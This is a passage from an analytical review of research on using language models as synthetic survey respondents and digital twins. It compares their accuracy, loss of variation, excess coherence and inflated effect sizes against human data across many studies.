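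A newspaper that only wants the average would be unaffected here, but a campaign that wants to know whether voters who favour higher taxes also favour immigration would get a badly wrong answer.

### The case for algorithmic fidelity

Whether a model can achieve algorithmic fidelity, Argyle and colleagues' standard for simulated samples, depends on what kind of bias it has. Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 had learned many slants, each tied to a kind of person, and that a suitable backstory would bring out the right one. This differs from the common description of a language model's bias as a single slant, perhaps towards the views of whoever writes most online. If they are right, researchers can compensate for unrepresentative training text by choosing backstories in the same proportions as the real population.

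Their results on voting supported this. They gave GPT-3 backstories of respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running US survey, and its simulated votes correlated with the real ones at 0.90 to 0.94, according to the summary in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026). These are *tetrachoric* correlations, which assume a continuous preference behind each either-or choice and come out higher than ordinary correlations on the same data. The result is still striking, because GPT-3 was not trained to predict votes.

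Voting was also an easy test, because the backstories included party and ideology, which predict most American votes. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, gave ChatGPT the harder task of rating how personas based on real ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020 felt about various social and political groups. The average ratings looked very similar to the human ones. But when the researchers estimated how the ratings varied with traits such as party, 48% of the estimates differed significantly from those in the human data. The ratings also varied less than the human ones and changed with prompt wording and model updates.

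### Opinions that fit together too well

Political scientists use the word *constraint* for how far a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinions on others. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) measured constraint in 28 language models. They gave the models demographic personas and 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey, a large US survey, and compared the correlations between the models' answers with those between the human respondents' answers.

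One of their measures is the share of variation that a single underlying dimension can explain. In the six-person example, that share is 65% for the real answers and 87.5% for the simulated ones. Barrie and Cerina found substantially more constraint in the models than in people. The models overemphasised the main dimension and missed weaker patterns that cut across it, such as being left-wing on taxes but conservative on religion.

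When they accounted for demographic traits, constraint fell far more for the models than for people. This fits Bang and colleagues' finding that a few traits determine too much of a persona's answers. Real people's opinions are also linked in ways that demographics do not capture.

The same thing happens with European data. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes 14,000 synthetic respondents, each based on one participant in the European Social Survey, which covered 28 countries. On 15 attitude questions, the human answers had nearly ten effective dimensions and the simulated ones about five. The number would be 15 if the opinions were all unrelated and one if they all followed from a single opinion.

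These are mostly political questions, on which people may expect opinions to be correlated. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, also found excessive coherence in answers about work. Their human data come from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 questions about organisational change, engagement and job performance. The researchers gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, education, sector and whether they were managers.

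A typical employee's answers had a standard deviation of 1.19 points across the questionnaire, compared with 0.79 for the simulated employees. The questionnaire has groups of questions that measure different things, such as doing one's own tasks well and contributing beyond them. By a standard test, 33% of the pairs of groups were too similar to count as separate in the human data, compared with an average of 67% in the simulated data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model may treat a persona as generally hardworking and give similar answers to every question about work, but they did not test this.

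This excessive coherence can produce false findings. In the human data, people with better attitudes to change were more engaged, and more engaged people rated their own performance higher. The estimated indirect effect of attitudes on performance through engagement was 0.16 for the employees and 0.42 for the median model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė then tested seven similar indirect effects that were not significant in the human data. Four were significant in the combined simulated data.

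They nevertheless conclude that models are good enough for a pilot study that only needs the direction of an effect. Their own test of the seven chains is a reason for caution, because a researcher running a pilot usually does not know whether an effect exists.

### Comparing the models with simple statistics

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also asked whether a language model does better than a much simpler method. A *Gaussian copula* is a statistical model that records how often people choose each answer and which answers tend to go together, then generates new sets of answers with the same patterns. It does not use the wording of the questions. The researchers fitted one to the answers of the 163 employees who were not among the 100, and scored its output the same way they scored the output of the language models. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the spread of answers, their correlations,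 their reliability, the indirect effect and the differences between groups.

| Source of the 100 sets of answers | Similarity to all 263 employees |
|---|---|
| The same 100 employees' real answers | 0.886 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 employees | 0.824 |
| Best of the 37 language models | 0.814 |
| Weakest of the 37 language models | 0.586 |
| Average of all 37 models' answers | 0.560 |

Averaging the models produced a worse result than any single model, because it removed most of the remaining differences between people. The models also tended to make the same errors, which averaging cannot cancel out.

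The copula had the large advantage of access to 163 real people's answers to the same questionnaire. Giving the language models some real people's answers as examples did not close the gap. The result shows that a researcher who already has a modest human sample may gain little by adding a language model. It does not show that language models are useless for a new questionnaire, when the researcher has no such data and a simulation would be most useful.

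Newer, more advanced models have not reliably scored higher. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.74, compared with 0.79 for the earlier Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.61, compared with 0.74 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers finalized their list of models in June 2026 and mostly ran them with minimal reasoning. When they gave six models more reasoning, three improved and three got worse.

### Flattened groups and exaggerated differences

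Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that models leave out the variety within a group and may misportray the group by describing it as outsiders imagine it. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė summarise one consequence, that prompts naming a single trait produce a small number of generic characters. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a report for the Pew Research Center, found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to give some answers almost unanimously.

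A standard formula shows how both can happen at once. If Y is a person's answer, then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | traits]) + E[Var(Y | traits)]

The first term is the variation between groups with different traits, and the second is the average variation among people with the same traits. In the six-person example, the real answers on immigration have a variance of 1.67, all of it within the parties. The simulated answers have a variance of 0.67, of which 0.44 is between the parties. The simulation understates the variation within each party and exaggerates the difference between the parties.

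For many questions, answers vary far more within groups than between them. Hu and Collier (2024) studied subjective judgements of text in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*. As Taday Morocho and colleagues describe the results, persona traits explained only a small share of the variation in people's judgements, and adding personas to a prompt shifted the models' predictions modestly. Consistent with this, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that giving the copula the employees' profiles did not improve its overall score on people outside the data used to fit it.

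A model that gives each persona the most typical answer for its traits therefore leaves out most of the variation. *AI-generated survey data*, a set of research notes, describes an extreme case. A simulation of the 2020 US presidential election came very close to the overall result, but 99.96% of its Democrats and 99.22% of its Republicans voted for their own party's candidate, so a campaign trying to find and persuade defectors would have almost none to study.

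Errors can also be larger for some groups than for others. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that Pew's synthetic surveys were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. In Taday Morocho and colleagues' test on the US part of the World Values Survey, the Qwen model with personas matched 40.7% of white respondents' answers and 36.8% of Black respondents'. The gap was slightly larger without personas (40.3% and 35.2%), so the personas did not cause it.

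Models do not always exaggerate differences between groups. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one fact in each employee's profile and had the models answer again. Turning a non-manager into a manager moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations on average, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing the level of education moved them by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44, though that figure rests on only 15 employees with secondary education. Changing gender moved them by 0.06, and men and women in the human sample did not differ significantly. Models may exaggerate more in political surveys because people write far more about how parties and ethnic groups differ than about how managers differ from other employees.

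### Whether more personal detail helps

Taday Morocho and colleagues tested whether giving a model a persona with eight traits helped it match people's answers to 31 questions. Llama 2 matched 37.0% of answers without a persona and 36.6% with one, while Qwen matched 39.1% without and 39.8% with. Neither change was statistically significant. Random guessing would match 27.3%. Both models are small and at least one is old, so the result may not apply to stronger models.

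*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and much richer data. The LISS panel has surveyed the same Dutch households repeatedly, so the study could build each persona from a person's answers before 2023 and test it on that person's later answers. It drew samples of 500 people and compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives GPT-5.4's results on the panel's regular questionnaires. In the last column, 0 would mean that the simulated and human answers had identical distributions.

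| Information about each person | Answers that match the person's own | Distance from the human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background facts and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| The same, plus the most relevant earlier answers | 53.1% | 0.306 |

More information brought the distribution of answers much closer to the human one but raised the rate of individual matches by only about five percentage points. The researchers also sorted the real people into clusters with similar answers, as a market researcher might, and did the same with the personas. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, all of GPT-5.4's personas scored 0.000, and the best result from any model was 0.133.

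Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, reached a less favourable conclusion. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, the company surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer products and interviewed them with an AI moderator. It then had a model simulate the survey using no personal information, demographic personas, or demographics plus the full interview transcripts. Demographic personas roughly tripled the error compared with asking the model what percentage of people would choose each answer. Adding the transcripts halved the loss of variation, but the simulation still did worse than asking for the percentages directly.

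Much of the disagreement between Jia and colleagues and Prolific comes from their different baselines. Jia and colleagues compared personas with asking a model the same question 500 times without describing anyone. A model tends to repeat itself when it receives the same prompt, so even crude personas should make the spread of answers more realistic. Prolific compared its personas with a direct estimate of the percentages, which is much harder to beat.

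Prolific also found that making each persona choose one answer can distort the distribution of answers. Suppose 60% of the people who fit a persona support a policy. If the model always picks the likelier answer, every such persona will support it. This correctly predicts the majority but overstates support by 40 points. Prolific reduced the error by 35% to 48% by having the model give a probability for each answer instead. No method, including a statistical correction, was as accurate as a second human sample. Andrew Gordon, the study's first author, noted that the study's worst method for reproducing the distribution was among the best at predicting the most popular answer.

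Adding demographic facts did not always help. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's models averaged 0.67 when given an employee's gender and age, 0.61 when also given role and education, and 0.70 with the full profile. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* reports that personas built from unrelated data rarely did better than a prompt naming a single demographic trait. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026), recent models improved substantially when given real answers to other questions in the same survey.

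### A better result in product research

The most favourable commercial result comes from the data science consultancy PyMC Labs and the toothpaste maker Colgate-Palmolive. Research Live's *LLMs could simulate human survey responses, finds study* reports that the researchers had language models answer as synthetic consumers in 57 surveys about personal care products, which had 9,300 human responses.

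The simulated consumer first explained in words, rather than with a number, how likely they were to buy the product. Software then compared the meaning of that text with the points on the rating scale and turned it into a spread of likely ratings. A lukewarm reply might count partly as a 3 and partly as a 4. This avoids the loss of variation that comes from forcing every persona to choose one answer, which fits Prolific's finding about probabilities.

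GPT-4o reached 90.2% of the highest correlation that the reliability of the human data would allow. This is a strong result for a company that wants to know which of ten product ideas to develop further. However, it concerns products' average ratings, so it is not evidence that the model can tell which customers would like them. The survey respondents were also answering a hypothetical question. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the researchers did not compare the simulated answers with actual purchases.

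Other results are also encouraging. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* describes a study of laptops in which GPT-3.5's estimates of how much people would pay for storage and memory were 64% to 90% of the human figures. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of life stories that differed in things like income and lifespan to GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans. The paper reports that the model's choice helps predict which life a person would prefer.

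Optimists think many of the remaining failures can be fixed. *Position* (2025), whose subtitle describes social simulation as "a promising research method", suggests asking a model to predict answers as an expert instead of playing a persona. This could reduce chat models' tendency to please the user. Prolific's success with direct estimates partly supports this advice.

### Who benefits from the results

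Many of the companies publishing these comparisons sell either human respondents or simulated ones. Prolific recruits human participants and would lose business if simulations replaced them. So would Verasight, a US polling company that sells access to its own panel and has published several critical reports. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic surveys missed the margin between the two main parties by 8.3 points across 14 races, compared with 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. (Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses.)

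Companies that sell or use these simulations also have a financial interest in them. Simile, which simulates human behaviour, raised $100 million in February 2026, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026). PyMC Labs works on generative AI and benefits from interest in its method, while Colgate-Palmolive would benefit from cheaper research. Promotional claims can go beyond the data. For example, *How Colgate Replaced a $50k Survey with 8 Prompts*, by hugobowne, describes the synthetic consumers as matching "real human purchasing behaviour", although the surveys measured only what people said they would buy.

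These interests are a reason to look closely at which baseline and measure a company chose, but they do not explain the main negative findings. Academic researchers who do not sell panels also found too little variation and too much coherence.

### Which questions models answer well

Jia and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a model answered correctly was how much people agreed on the answer. Models did best on questions with few possible answers, especially yes-or-no questions, and for people whose answers were common. Part of the reason is that if 95% of people give the same answer, a model that always gives it will be right 95% of the time without simulating anyone. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) therefore proposes judging models against simple baselines.

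Accuracy also varied by subject, with simulated answers closest to the human distribution on family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity. A persona that includes someone's marital status and number of children already contains the answers to some questions about family life. Political and religious views change slowly, so a person's earlier answers are a good guide to later ones. The results were worse on personality and on social life and leisure, which depend more on personal experience. For example, two retired widowers with the same income may have very different social lives.

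Accuracy was similar across gender, age and type of household. Jia and colleagues did not compare parties or ethnic groups, so this result does not contradict Pew's finding about Republicans and Black adults.

Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that some of these failures are unavoidable with a fixed persona. They draw on three decades of personality research showing that people behave differently in different situations. They prove, under two assumptions, that no fixed persona can reproduce the part of a population's behaviour that is specific to that population and its circumstances, no matter how detailed the persona is or how large the model is. The proof depends on those assumptions, but the argument is consistent with the weak results on questions about daily experience.

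Small changes in presentation can also affect the answers. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large survey of US policy opinions and found that the models' answers were severely sensitive to prompt wording. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė translated their questionnaire from Lithuanian into English, the average answer to a question moved by 0.26 points, about five times the difference between two runs in the same language. Wording affects human answers too, but researchers cannot assume that a given change will affect a model in the same way.

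Models may also do better on questions that pollsters have asked many times. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* notes that pollsters have published thousands of results on Donald Trump, which models can learn from in training, and reports that models did much worse on new questions. Independent researchers should repeat this test, because Verasight sells surveys of real people and has an interest in the result. If the result holds, simulations will be least reliable where companies most need them, since existing polls already answer the questions that pollsters ask often.

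## Comparisons with particular people, couples and experiments

A simulated sample can reproduce the percentages in a survey and still give the wrong answers for most of the individuals in it. Some researchers therefore use stricter tests, which check whether a simulation predicts what one person answered, whether one couple stayed together, or how much one experiment changed people's behaviour. Models usually beat chance on these tests, but chance is often the wrong comparison, because a guess that uses no information about the person or couple can also do well.

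### Agents built from two-hour interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 real Americans. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours, following the American Voices Project script that Kang and colleagues later used to interview invented people. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person.

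The researchers needed the second round because people do not always give the same answer twice. Suppose Nora answers 100 questions and, two weeks later, gives the same answer to 80 of them. If an agent matches 68 of her original answers, dividing its score by hers gives a *normalised accuracy* of 68/80, or 0.85. In the study, agents matched 68.85% of participants' answers, participants repeated 81.25% of their own, and the average normalised accuracy was 0.85. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71.

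Dividing by retest consistency is fair in one respect, since a simulation can't be expected to predict answers that change from one fortnight to the next. But a score of 0.85 doesn't mean that the agent captures 85% of what makes Nora different from other people. In November 2026, Park and colleagues published a revision that used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. The revision includes a useful baseline that ignores the individual and always chooses the most common answer to each question.

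| | Answers matched | Divided by retest consistency | Progress from the baseline to retest consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Agent built from an interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

A method that uses no information about Nora already scores 0.75. A two-hour interview moves the agent halfway from that score to Nora's own consistency, which is still a substantial improvement.

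Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1.0. An undecided person who says yes 60% of the time will repeat their earlier answer only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). An agent that always predicts yes for this person is right 60% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 1.15 (0.6 / 0.52).

Agents performed about equally well whether they were built from interviews or questionnaires. In an earlier 2026 version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, retitled *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports*, agents built from interviews reached 83% of participants' retest consistency and agents built from survey answers reached 82%. Agents built from both reached 86%, compared with 74% for agents given only demographics.

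The interviews helped mainly because of the facts they contained. According to the November revision, they directly contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and enough information to infer the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers replaced each transcript with a bullet-point summary, which removed the person's own way of talking, the share of matching answers fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%, so an agent can do well on this test without sounding like the person. Deleting a random 80% of the transcript lowered the share to 67.1%.

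What participants said about themselves helped agents predict their other answers, but not how they would treat other players in economic games with money at stake. The researchers converted each choice in the games, such as how much money to share, to a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The error was 0.27 for agents with demographic information, 0.28 for agents with interviews, and 0.29 for agents with both interviews and survey answers. When participants played again, their own choices differed from their first ones by only 0.21, so their behaviour was at least partly predictable. On average, the agents' choices were closer than the participants' to those that would earn the most money.

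Park and two co-authors later founded Simile, the simulation company, and another co-author holds equity in it. The team designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. To protect participants' privacy, the team has not released the interviews publicly, so outside researchers cannot easily check how much the transcripts reveal.

### Digital twins and new questions

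A digital twin is more useful if it can answer questions unlike those used to build it. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested this with people who had spent almost two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. The researchers invited them back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and misinformation, and 1,784 took part. They then gave GPT-4.1 each participant's earlier answers and asked it the same new questions.

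For each of 164 outcomes, the researchers measured how far the twin's answer was from the person's, as a share of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one-sixth of the scale, so its accuracy is 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's.

| Information about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
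|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins built from nearly two and a half hours of answers were no more accurate than personas built from 14 demographic facts. The difference was 0.002, well within chance, although the correlation did improve. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen using an example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point for each person, but the twins correctly show which person feels less in control.

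Even so, a correlation of 0.197 is weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and their average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average. The researchers estimate that asking about ten real people would give the average just as accurately.

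Park and colleagues report much higher correlations, such as 0.83 for personality, but they calculate them separately for each person, comparing the agent's scores with the person's own across several traits. Most people describe themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so an agent that gave everyone the same typical profile would correlate well with most individuals. Agents given only demographic information reached 0.73, although their average error was no smaller than if they had given everyone the sample average. Peng and colleagues instead take one question at a time and compare across people, so an agent that gave everyone the same profile would score zero. A company that wants to know which of its customers will buy a product needs a correlation across people.

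The measures do not explain all of the disagreement. In their November revision, Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng and colleagues' tests, which compares each simulation with the person it represents and with a generic simulation that has no information about anyone. Agents with only demographics gave the same answer as the generic simulation 75% of the time and as the person 61% of the time. Agents with interviews and survey answers matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. In Peng and colleagues' study, by contrast, the full twins resembled the generic simulation more than they resembled the person.

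One possible reason is the choice of model, though Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and got their best correlation, 0.232, from GPT-4.1. The questions are a more likely reason. The General Social Survey covers work, religion, politics and other subjects that people discuss when they tell their life story. People's life stories don't reveal whether they would share a particular article or accept an algorithm's hiring decision. This explanation fits the failure on the economic games and Jia and colleagues' finding that earlier answers barely improved individual matches in the Dutch LISS panel. Running the newest agents on the Columbia team's 164 outcomes would test it directly.

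Some of the twins' errors were systematic. They were more likely than the people they simulated to believe that people are fair and can be trusted, and more accepting of hiring by algorithm. They reported using Netflix and TikTok less. They were less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education or strong political views. Their answers also correlated less with people's answers on questions where one answer makes a better impression, which is a serious weakness for simulating family quarrels, in which people often do things they would rather not admit.

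A company may be able to build twins of similar quality from data it already has. *Synthetic Personalities* used a general German panel survey not designed for this purpose, and its twins' accuracy and correlations were of the same order of magnitude as those of published twins built from purpose-made interviews or surveys. This is evidence that twins can be built without purpose-made data, but it is weaker evidence that they are good, because the published correlations can be weak. The paper did not test brand and product choices.

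### Predicting what households buy

Purchase records should be a better test than questionnaires because they show what people did. *Synthetic Consumers Are Not Fake Humans*, by Adriana Rocha in Research World, describes a comparison with two years of grocery purchases by 2,500 US households. Rocha's team calculated 39 features of each household's shopping, such as basket size and brand loyalty, and had six models predict how the household would behave in 22 situations.

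According to Research World's *Why Your AI Persona is Lying to You*, the models did best on features people use to describe themselves, such as price sensitivity, with an average correlation of 0.31. The average for shopping frequency and basket size was only 0.12. Few people think of themselves as someone who goes to the supermarket 2.3 times a week, so the training text probably contains little about how such a person behaves. The models also failed to simulate completely loyal customers. When the price of a household's usual brand went up, the simulated household switched to save money, even when the records showed that the real household always bought the same brand.

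Adding personality scores to the purchase records made every model's predictions worse. Removing them improved accuracy by 17% to 160%, though even a small gain can be a large percentage when accuracy is low. Rocha suggests that models treat the scores as a character to play. If a persona is described as open to new experiences, the model may have it try new brands regardless of its purchase history.

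Rocha concludes that the method is useful for screening early product ideas but not for forecasting purchases. Rocha founded two companies and published these results in a trade magazine, with the full paper available on request. In some of the test situations, the answer treated as correct seems to have been another prediction. In one, the shop has completely changed its layout. The simulated customer grumbles and adapts, while the household's data "suggested a much higher likelihood of frustration" and of changing shops. Purchase records can show that a household shops regularly, but not how it would react to a new layout unless its own shop had introduced one.

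An earlier part of the same project compared real families in Peru with their simulated "digital twins". The twins were close to the real families on practical matters such as budgeting but much further from them on feelings, which simulated family conversations depend on. For example, a mother on a very low income told an interviewer she was terrified that her children might leave home, while her twin called it "a challenge, but I would feel proud".

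### RELATE-Sim and the future of a couple

A couple is harder to predict than a person, because the outcome depends on how two people treat each other. *RELATE-Sim* simulates important moments in real couples' relationships to predict whether they will stay together. It uses questionnaires the couples filled in at the start of a long-term study, and checks its predictions against their relationship status two years later.

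First, a language model creates a persona for each partner. It summarises the answers to several questionnaires, which cover how the person behaves in conflict and handles stress, and how their partner sees their daily life and friends. It then combines the summaries into a persona of 200 to 300 words and adds five to seven rules about what the person tends to do in particular circumstances. The two partners' descriptions can disagree, as those of real partners often do.

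A program called the Scene Master then puts the couple through a series of *turning points*, which relationship researchers define as events associated with a change in a relationship. It has a bank of 1,443 scenarios written by a language model, including talks about exclusivity, apologies, moving to another city and competition from another person. It selects one that suits the couple and adds invented details. When the story reaches a decision, the Scene Master chooses which partner has to act and offers that partner's agent three or four options. The agent picks one and gives a reason.

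Each agent has a long-term memory containing its personality and background, a record of important moments from earlier scenes, and a short-term memory of the current scene. To decide which memories *m* are relevant to the current situation *c*, the software adds together two kinds of similarity:

similarity(m, c) = cos(meaning of m, meaning of c) + λ × cos(emotion of m, current emotion)

Here "cos" measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and λ sets the weight given to emotion. During an argument about money, the agent could therefore recall an earlier argument about money, or a scene about something else in which it felt equally humiliated.

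After each scene, a model rates the couple's commitment and records features such as unresolved conflict, attempts at repair and how clearly the partners have stated their intentions. These features influence what happens next, so an unresolved quarrel may lead to a scene about making up. The researchers ran the whole simulation five times per couple, and each scene took 34 model calls.

They then grouped 71 couples by whether their relationship status had advanced or declined after two years, and compared the two groups. The table shows average predicted commitment on a five-point scale.

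| | From personas alone | After the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Status advanced | 3.103 | 2.776 |
| Status declined | 3.048 | 2.606 |
| Gap | 0.056 | 0.170 |

The paper emphasises that the simulation tripled the gap, but the gap started close to zero and, at 0.170, is still very small on this scale. The comparison also has no significance test. The averages from personas alone are what whole-number ratings of 29 and 42 couples would produce, so the two groups were probably those sizes. If so, the gap would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation between couples was below about 0.36 points. The paper also defines the groups inconsistently, since elsewhere it counts couples whose status did not change among those that failed to improve.

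The second result looks stronger. Predictions based on the simulations were right about whether a couple had separated or stayed together for 65 of 101 couples (64.4%), compared with 49 (48.5%) for predictions from the personas alone. The paper tests both figures against 50%, which would be the right comparison if half the couples had separated. But if 70 had stayed together, for example, always predicting "together" would be right 69% of the time, more often than the simulations.

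The group sizes allow a rough estimate of this baseline. The 101 couples included some whose status had not changed. If they were the original 71 plus 30 unchanged couples, at most 42 separated, so at least 59 stayed together. Always predicting "together" would then be right for at least 59 couples, or 58%. The simulation was right for only six more than 59, a difference that could easily be luck.

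The comparison with the personas alone has other problems. The final prediction for each couple was the most common result of five simulations, and taking the most common of several predictions can improve accuracy even if the scenes add nothing. Giving the baseline five attempts as well would control for this. The reported confidence interval for the improvement, 2.3 to 29.3 percentage points, was calculated as if the two sets of predictions came from different couples. A better test would use only the couples on which the two methods disagreed. A comparison with a simple statistical model that used the same questionnaires would show whether the task needs a language model.

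Even a correct prediction would not show that the simulated scenes resemble the couple's life. The data came from a study originally about substance use, which did not record each partner's past, so the agents started without memories of what the couple had been through together. A simulated Ruth and Daniel built this way would have personalities but no memory of their quarrel about their mother's house. The turning points were also invented, and might never have happened to the couple. The researchers propose a more direct test for future work, in which real partners choose what they would do from the same three or four options as their agents.

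*Love First, Know Later* (2025) applies a similar idea to dating. It simulates interactions between two people's personas before judging whether the people are compatible, and tests these judgements against data on speed dating and divorce. Speed dating is easier to simulate faithfully because the participants are strangers, with no shared history that the simulation could omit.

### Predicting the results of experiments

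Simulations can also be tested against experiments in which a researcher shows each person one of several messages and measures how much each message changes people's answers. To predict the result, a simulation only has to get the difference between the groups right, even if it is wrong about individual people.

The largest test covers 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate how a range of Americans would respond to each version of an experiment's material. They predicted each effect by subtracting the average simulated response to one version from the average for another. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. The correlation was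 0.85 in an earlier working paper on a similar set of data, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. Human forecasters' pooled predictions were about as accurate as the model's.

Predicted effects can correlate highly with real ones and still be the wrong size. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 4 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8. The correlation is 1.0, although every prediction is double the real effect. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the study that GPT-4's predictions were similarly inflated, at about double the real effects on average. A charity choosing between two appeals could still use such predictions to pick the better one. But the number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect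 size, so a researcher who planned a study around a doubled effect would recruit only a quarter of the people required.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested the model on 15 *megastudies*, large experiments that compare many treatments at once. The correlations were lower, but similar to those of expert forecasters. Bickley adds that combined forecasts from the model and humans were more accurate than either alone, and that the model was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants. Pew found that its synthetic surveys were especially inaccurate for Republicans. Both findings can be true, because Pew measured opinions rather than how they change.

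The interview-based agents exaggerated effects even more. People in Park and colleagues' study took part in five experiments from an existing replication project, including one on whether people judge a harm to be worse when it was intentional. The table shows the median overestimate of the five effects for each type of agent.

| Information about each person | Effects too large by a factor of |
|---|---|
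| Demographics | 8.2 |
| Short self-description | 5.8 |
| Survey answers | 5.5 |
| Interview | 5.2 |
| Interview and survey answers | 4.9 |

These effects are too large partly because they are standardised, which inflates them when simulated people differ too little from each other. Richer information reduced the problem by making the answers more varied, but a researcher who used the best agents here to choose a sample size would still recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed.

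The predicted and real effects were nevertheless highly correlated, at 0.92 for the best-informed agents. With only five experiments, one extreme value can produce a correlation this high. The 2024 version of the paper reported a correlation of 0.98, but it listed an effect of 9.45 standard deviations in one experiment and effects below 1 in the other four. Without that experiment, the correlation would have been about 0.75. In the revision, the largest effect among participants is 0.90.

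The clearest advantage of the interviews was in an experiment where people showed no significant effect. Agents given only demographic information or a short self-description showed a significant effect, and agents given survey answers showed one in the opposite direction. Agents given interviews correctly showed none. This is a single case, but it is encouraging because predicting that something will not work can save a researcher a great deal of money.

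Simulations are less reliable when one factor changes the effect of another, which statisticians call an *interaction*. *The AI interviewer* describes a study by Cui and colleagues that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Interactions are common in close relationships. For example, an apology may calm or infuriate someone, depending on how many times she has heard it before. A model could correctly predict that apologies help on average and still be wrong about how a particular person will react.

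In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects*, Moon and colleagues simulated partisan dictator games, which involve an interaction of this kind because how much a player gives depends on both players' parties. When the simulations included the year of the experiment and reminders of the persona's party, their effects were much closer in size to the human effects than those in the other studies. A long backstory alone produced effects that were too small, so shrinking the predictions would not correct every simulation.

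### Whether the models had already seen the results

A model may correctly predict an experiment's result because its training text included the published paper. Researchers call this *contamination* or *leakage*. It is hard to rule out because companies rarely publish their training data, and a model that cannot reproduce a paper word for word may still have learned how people usually behave in a well-known experiment.

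Many of Ashokkumar and colleagues' 70 experiments had not been published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, and the correlation remained high for those experiments. Recall of the results therefore cannot explain the model's overall success. The model may still have learned from earlier research on similar messages, as human forecasters do. The method is likely to work less well where there is little such research.

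Peng and colleagues found signs of contamination in their digital twins. People tend to stick with whichever option is already selected, which is known as the *default effect*. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one. They also did not show two other well-known biases, in which adding a third product changes which of the other two people prefer. The two default experiments may have differed in ways other than novelty, so the results do not prove contamination. But a researcher who had used only the classic experiment would have concluded that the twins share this human bias.

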